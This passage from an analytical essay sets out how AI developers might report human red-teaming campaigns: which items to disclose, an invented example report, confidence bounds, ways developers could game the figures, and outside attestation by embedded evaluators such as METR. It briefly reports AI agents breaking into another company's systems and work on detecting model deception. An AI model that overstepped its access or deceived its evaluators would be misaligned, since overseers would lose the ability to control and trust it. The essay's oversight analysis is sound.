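| Threat model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of testers | Yes | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Expertise | Yes | Graders and human baseline only | Yes | No | Possibly |
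| Hours | Yes | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Access and safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Attempts | No | Yes, as items and runs | Left to other guidance | Yes | Possibly |
| Successes | By the organiser's own criteria | Yes, as scores | Left to other guidance | Yes | Harms, not necessarily counts |
| Confidence interval or bound | No | Yes | Left to other guidance | Yes | No |
| Findings at each severity grade | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
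| Baseline or control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Decision rule | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

The threat model is the only item on all five lists, and it is a description rather than a number. Access, a baseline and a decision rule each appear clearly on three lists. Only Feffer and colleagues ask for the number of testers, and only Kaur asks how alike the attempts were and how often the testers succeed on a positive control. Only Staufer and colleagues ask when the findings expire, and only McCaslin and colleagues ask how long staff had to interpret the results.

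The lists that cover people include little about counts, and vice versa. Combining them would give readers both, which they need to interpret a null result from human testers.

None of the lists explicitly includes a severity breakdown, though practitioners may have had one in mind. STREAM was written for tests with scores, and Kaur's template treats each result as harmful or not. A developer could work around this by filling in Kaur's counts three times, for severe findings, for findings that were moderate or worse, and for all successes. For the invented campaign, the counts would be 0, 7 and 48, each out of 1,920.

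### A minimal report for the invented campaign

The table combines items from the five lists and adds the severity breakdown. Some details, such as the testers' expertise and the number of fixes, are new and invented. The last column shows what could be true if the developer published only the sentence "Red teaming found no severe concerns".

| Item | Minimal report | What the one-line summary leaves possible |
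|---|---|---|
| Threat model | People without specialist training who want help causing serious harm | Any attacker, or none in particular |
| Model and access | Release version, safeguards on, ordinary product access | An early version with different safeguards |
| Testers | 12 external: 5 professional red-teamers, 7 subject specialists | One employee |
| Time | 40 hours each, 480 in all | An afternoon |
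| Attempts | 1,920 | Ten |
| Successes | 48 (2.5%), under a published rule; not an estimate of how often future attacks will work | None, or most attempts |
| Severity | 41 low, 7 moderate, 0 severe; a second reviewer graded 38, 10 and 0 | Hundreds of moderate findings |
| Upper bound for severe findings | 0.16% of attempts if all were independent; 22% of similar testers | Almost any rate |
| Positive control | 9 of 12 testers found a known dangerous ability in a reference model within 40 hours | Testers who could not have found one |
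| Decision rule | Fixed before testing: no release with an unfixed severe finding | A rule chosen after the results |
| Fixes | 5 moderate findings fixed before release, 2 still open | No fixes |

The middle column would take up less than half a page of a system card and does not describe how any attack worked. The count of two open findings is the most sensitive entry, and a developer could reasonably delay publishing it until after fixing both.

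Publishing only the smaller of the two upper bounds would make the model look safer than the evidence supports. The 2.5% success rate also looks more precise than it is. If all the attempts were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 1.9% to 3.3%. A rough correction for the modest similarity assumed earlier among each tester's attempts (an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1) widens the interval to between 0.8% and 7.3%. A reader who knows that 12 people made the attempts can work out both intervals.

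The control result of 9 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 43%. Even at that rate, the chance that all 12 testers would miss a similar ability in the new model is about 0.1%. If the testers worked separately and the reference model was no easier to probe, the null result would therefore be strong evidence that the new model lacks such an ability.

### Gaming, false comparison and cost

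Developers could game these numbers. If the developer added 10,000 automated attempts of a kind it already knew the model would refuse, the success rate would fall from 2.5% to 0.4% and the upper bound for severe findings from 0.16% to 0.025%, without anyone learning anything new about the model. The developer could also pay 100 crowdworkers for an hour each, which would raise the headcount from 12 to 112 but the hours by only a fifth.

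Reporting people and software separately would reveal the added automated attempts, and reporting headcount beside hours would reveal the added crowdworkers. The positive control, the share of testers who find a known ability, is harder to manipulate. If none of the 100 crowdworkers found the ability, that share would fall from 75% to 8%, so padding the team would make the result look worse. Kaur also recommends that developers register the categories of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria before testing, so that they can't choose the most flattering ones afterwards.

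These measures would not stop a developer from falsifying results. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests and data for its diesel cars. That case is a good argument for outside checks but a weak one for leaving numbers out, because a company willing to falsify measurements could even more easily write that it had found "no egregious concerns".

The objection that numbers invite false comparisons has better evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published benchmark results for over 5,000 models. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Two companies' red-team results would probably agree even less, because red-team campaigns lack the fixed questions that benchmarks have.

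In the same data, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting that a reader would need to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outsider had reported the same result, outsiders had given 16.6% of those settings and developers had given none. Comparisons fail in large part because these settings are missing, and developers can publish them. Publishing them can't make open-ended campaigns comparable, though, so the minimal report includes a warning beside the success rate.

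The objection that these numbers take too much work is stronger for some items than others. Developers already know the headcount and hours. If a second reviewer took 15 minutes over each of the 48 successes, regrading them would take 12 hours, or 2.5% of the time the testers spent. The positive control would take much longer. Giving the same 12 people 40 hours each with a reference model would add 480 hours, doubling the testers' time. A developer might reuse the result for its next three releases, which would spread the extra time to 120 hours per release, but only if the testers and conditions stayed similar. It would be reasonable to require the control for the most dangerous abilities and make it optional elsewhere.

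Long forms have another drawback. Reuel, Chim and colleagues argue that checklists are a heavy burden, duplicate work across teams and have not been widely adopted. Their system collects data automatically from existing sources, and they consider a partly completed record useful. It has no such source for human red-team campaigns, so someone would have to enter those figures by hand. This favours a list of about ten items over Kaur's 22, even though the longer list would support stronger conclusions.

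### Attestation by outsiders

Attestation, in which an outside evaluator inspects a developer's evidence and publicly confirms a claim, could reduce how much the developer needs to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend it for dangerous details. Instead of publishing these, the developer would give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in its report.

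Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further and argue that publication alone can't justify trust in frontier developers. Many details are legitimately confidential, interpreting them often takes experts, and outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1, so an attestation available today still depends partly on the developer's word. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

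#### How much an evaluator publishes

In their September 2026 paper on embedding evaluators inside AI companies, Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure. Evaluators could publish nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report with the evidence and reasoning.

For the invented campaign, a bare statement might be "An outside evaluator reviewed our red teaming in May". Readers would not learn what the evaluator found, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they could mistake participation for approval. A short summary might be "The evaluator agrees that red teaming found no severe concerns". This would make it less likely that the developer had lied, but readers still couldn't calculate an upper bound or learn about the seven moderate findings. Only a detailed report, or a summary that included the counts, would serve the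 same purpose as the minimal report.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. They would let developers redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would control the text and explain whether any redactions affected their conclusions.

Early assessments have come close to this in some respects. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) puts the team at three people. Readers therefore know the headcount and duration of both assessments.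 They know less about the four organisations that tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra.

Charnock and colleagues report that the team in the OpenAI investigation could not query the model involved and had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. They add that OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work and its terms.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* applied a similar approach to four developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring, and METR could publish without the companies' approval. The report gave the public information that the companies' own documents did not contain. However, it lacks some supporting context, and METR did not mark every omission, so readers face the same problem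 they have with system cards, to a lesser degree.

#### Anthropic and OpenAI since September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help attackers or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to share evidence and reasoned conclusions instead.

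Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

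Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The public most needs a trustworthy outside statement on this subject, because it covers claims about uplift and raises the strongest concern about dangerous details. SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. For now, readers can't know whether a missing or mild review reflects SecureBio's view or Anthropic's decision.

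OpenAI began later and with tighter limits. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for studying AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception. Of the projects, this one comes closest to checking the claims in a system card, though it concerns how models behave and not how much they help attackers.

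Critics have focused on the assessors' access. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, the company can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

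Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and expected their projects to be valuable, since nobody had forced OpenAI to accept them. But he argued that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access, and the announced terms support him. Those terms are less relevant to red-team figures, because an assessor can check how many people tested a model without reading Slack.

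#### Checking the invented report

An evaluator who attested to the minimal report would have a much smaller job than any of these projects. The evaluator could check the 12 testers against their contracts and the 480 hours against invoices. Checking the failed attempts would take longer, because a grader might have missed some successes among the 1,872 marked as failures. Suppose it missed 19, or about 1%. A random sample of 272 marked failures would then have a 95% chance of containing at least one of the 19. Reading the sample would take about 23 hours at five minutes per attempt.

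Some steps depend on the developer's honesty. A developer could remove an embarrassing session from the logs before the evaluator arrived, and a sample of the remaining sessions would not reveal that. Removing sessions would be riskier if the evaluator also interviewed a few testers chosen without the developer's help. Contracts that stop testers from speaking to evaluators would prevent these interviews.

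Attestation is a good substitute for publishing details that could help attackers. The evaluator could read the seven moderate findings and confirm that none deserved a higher grade, without publishing any of them. Attestation works poorly for the headcount, hours and attempts, which readers need for their own calculations. The evaluator's statement should also contain numbers, such as the 272 attempts sampled and how many of them a grader had marked wrongly.
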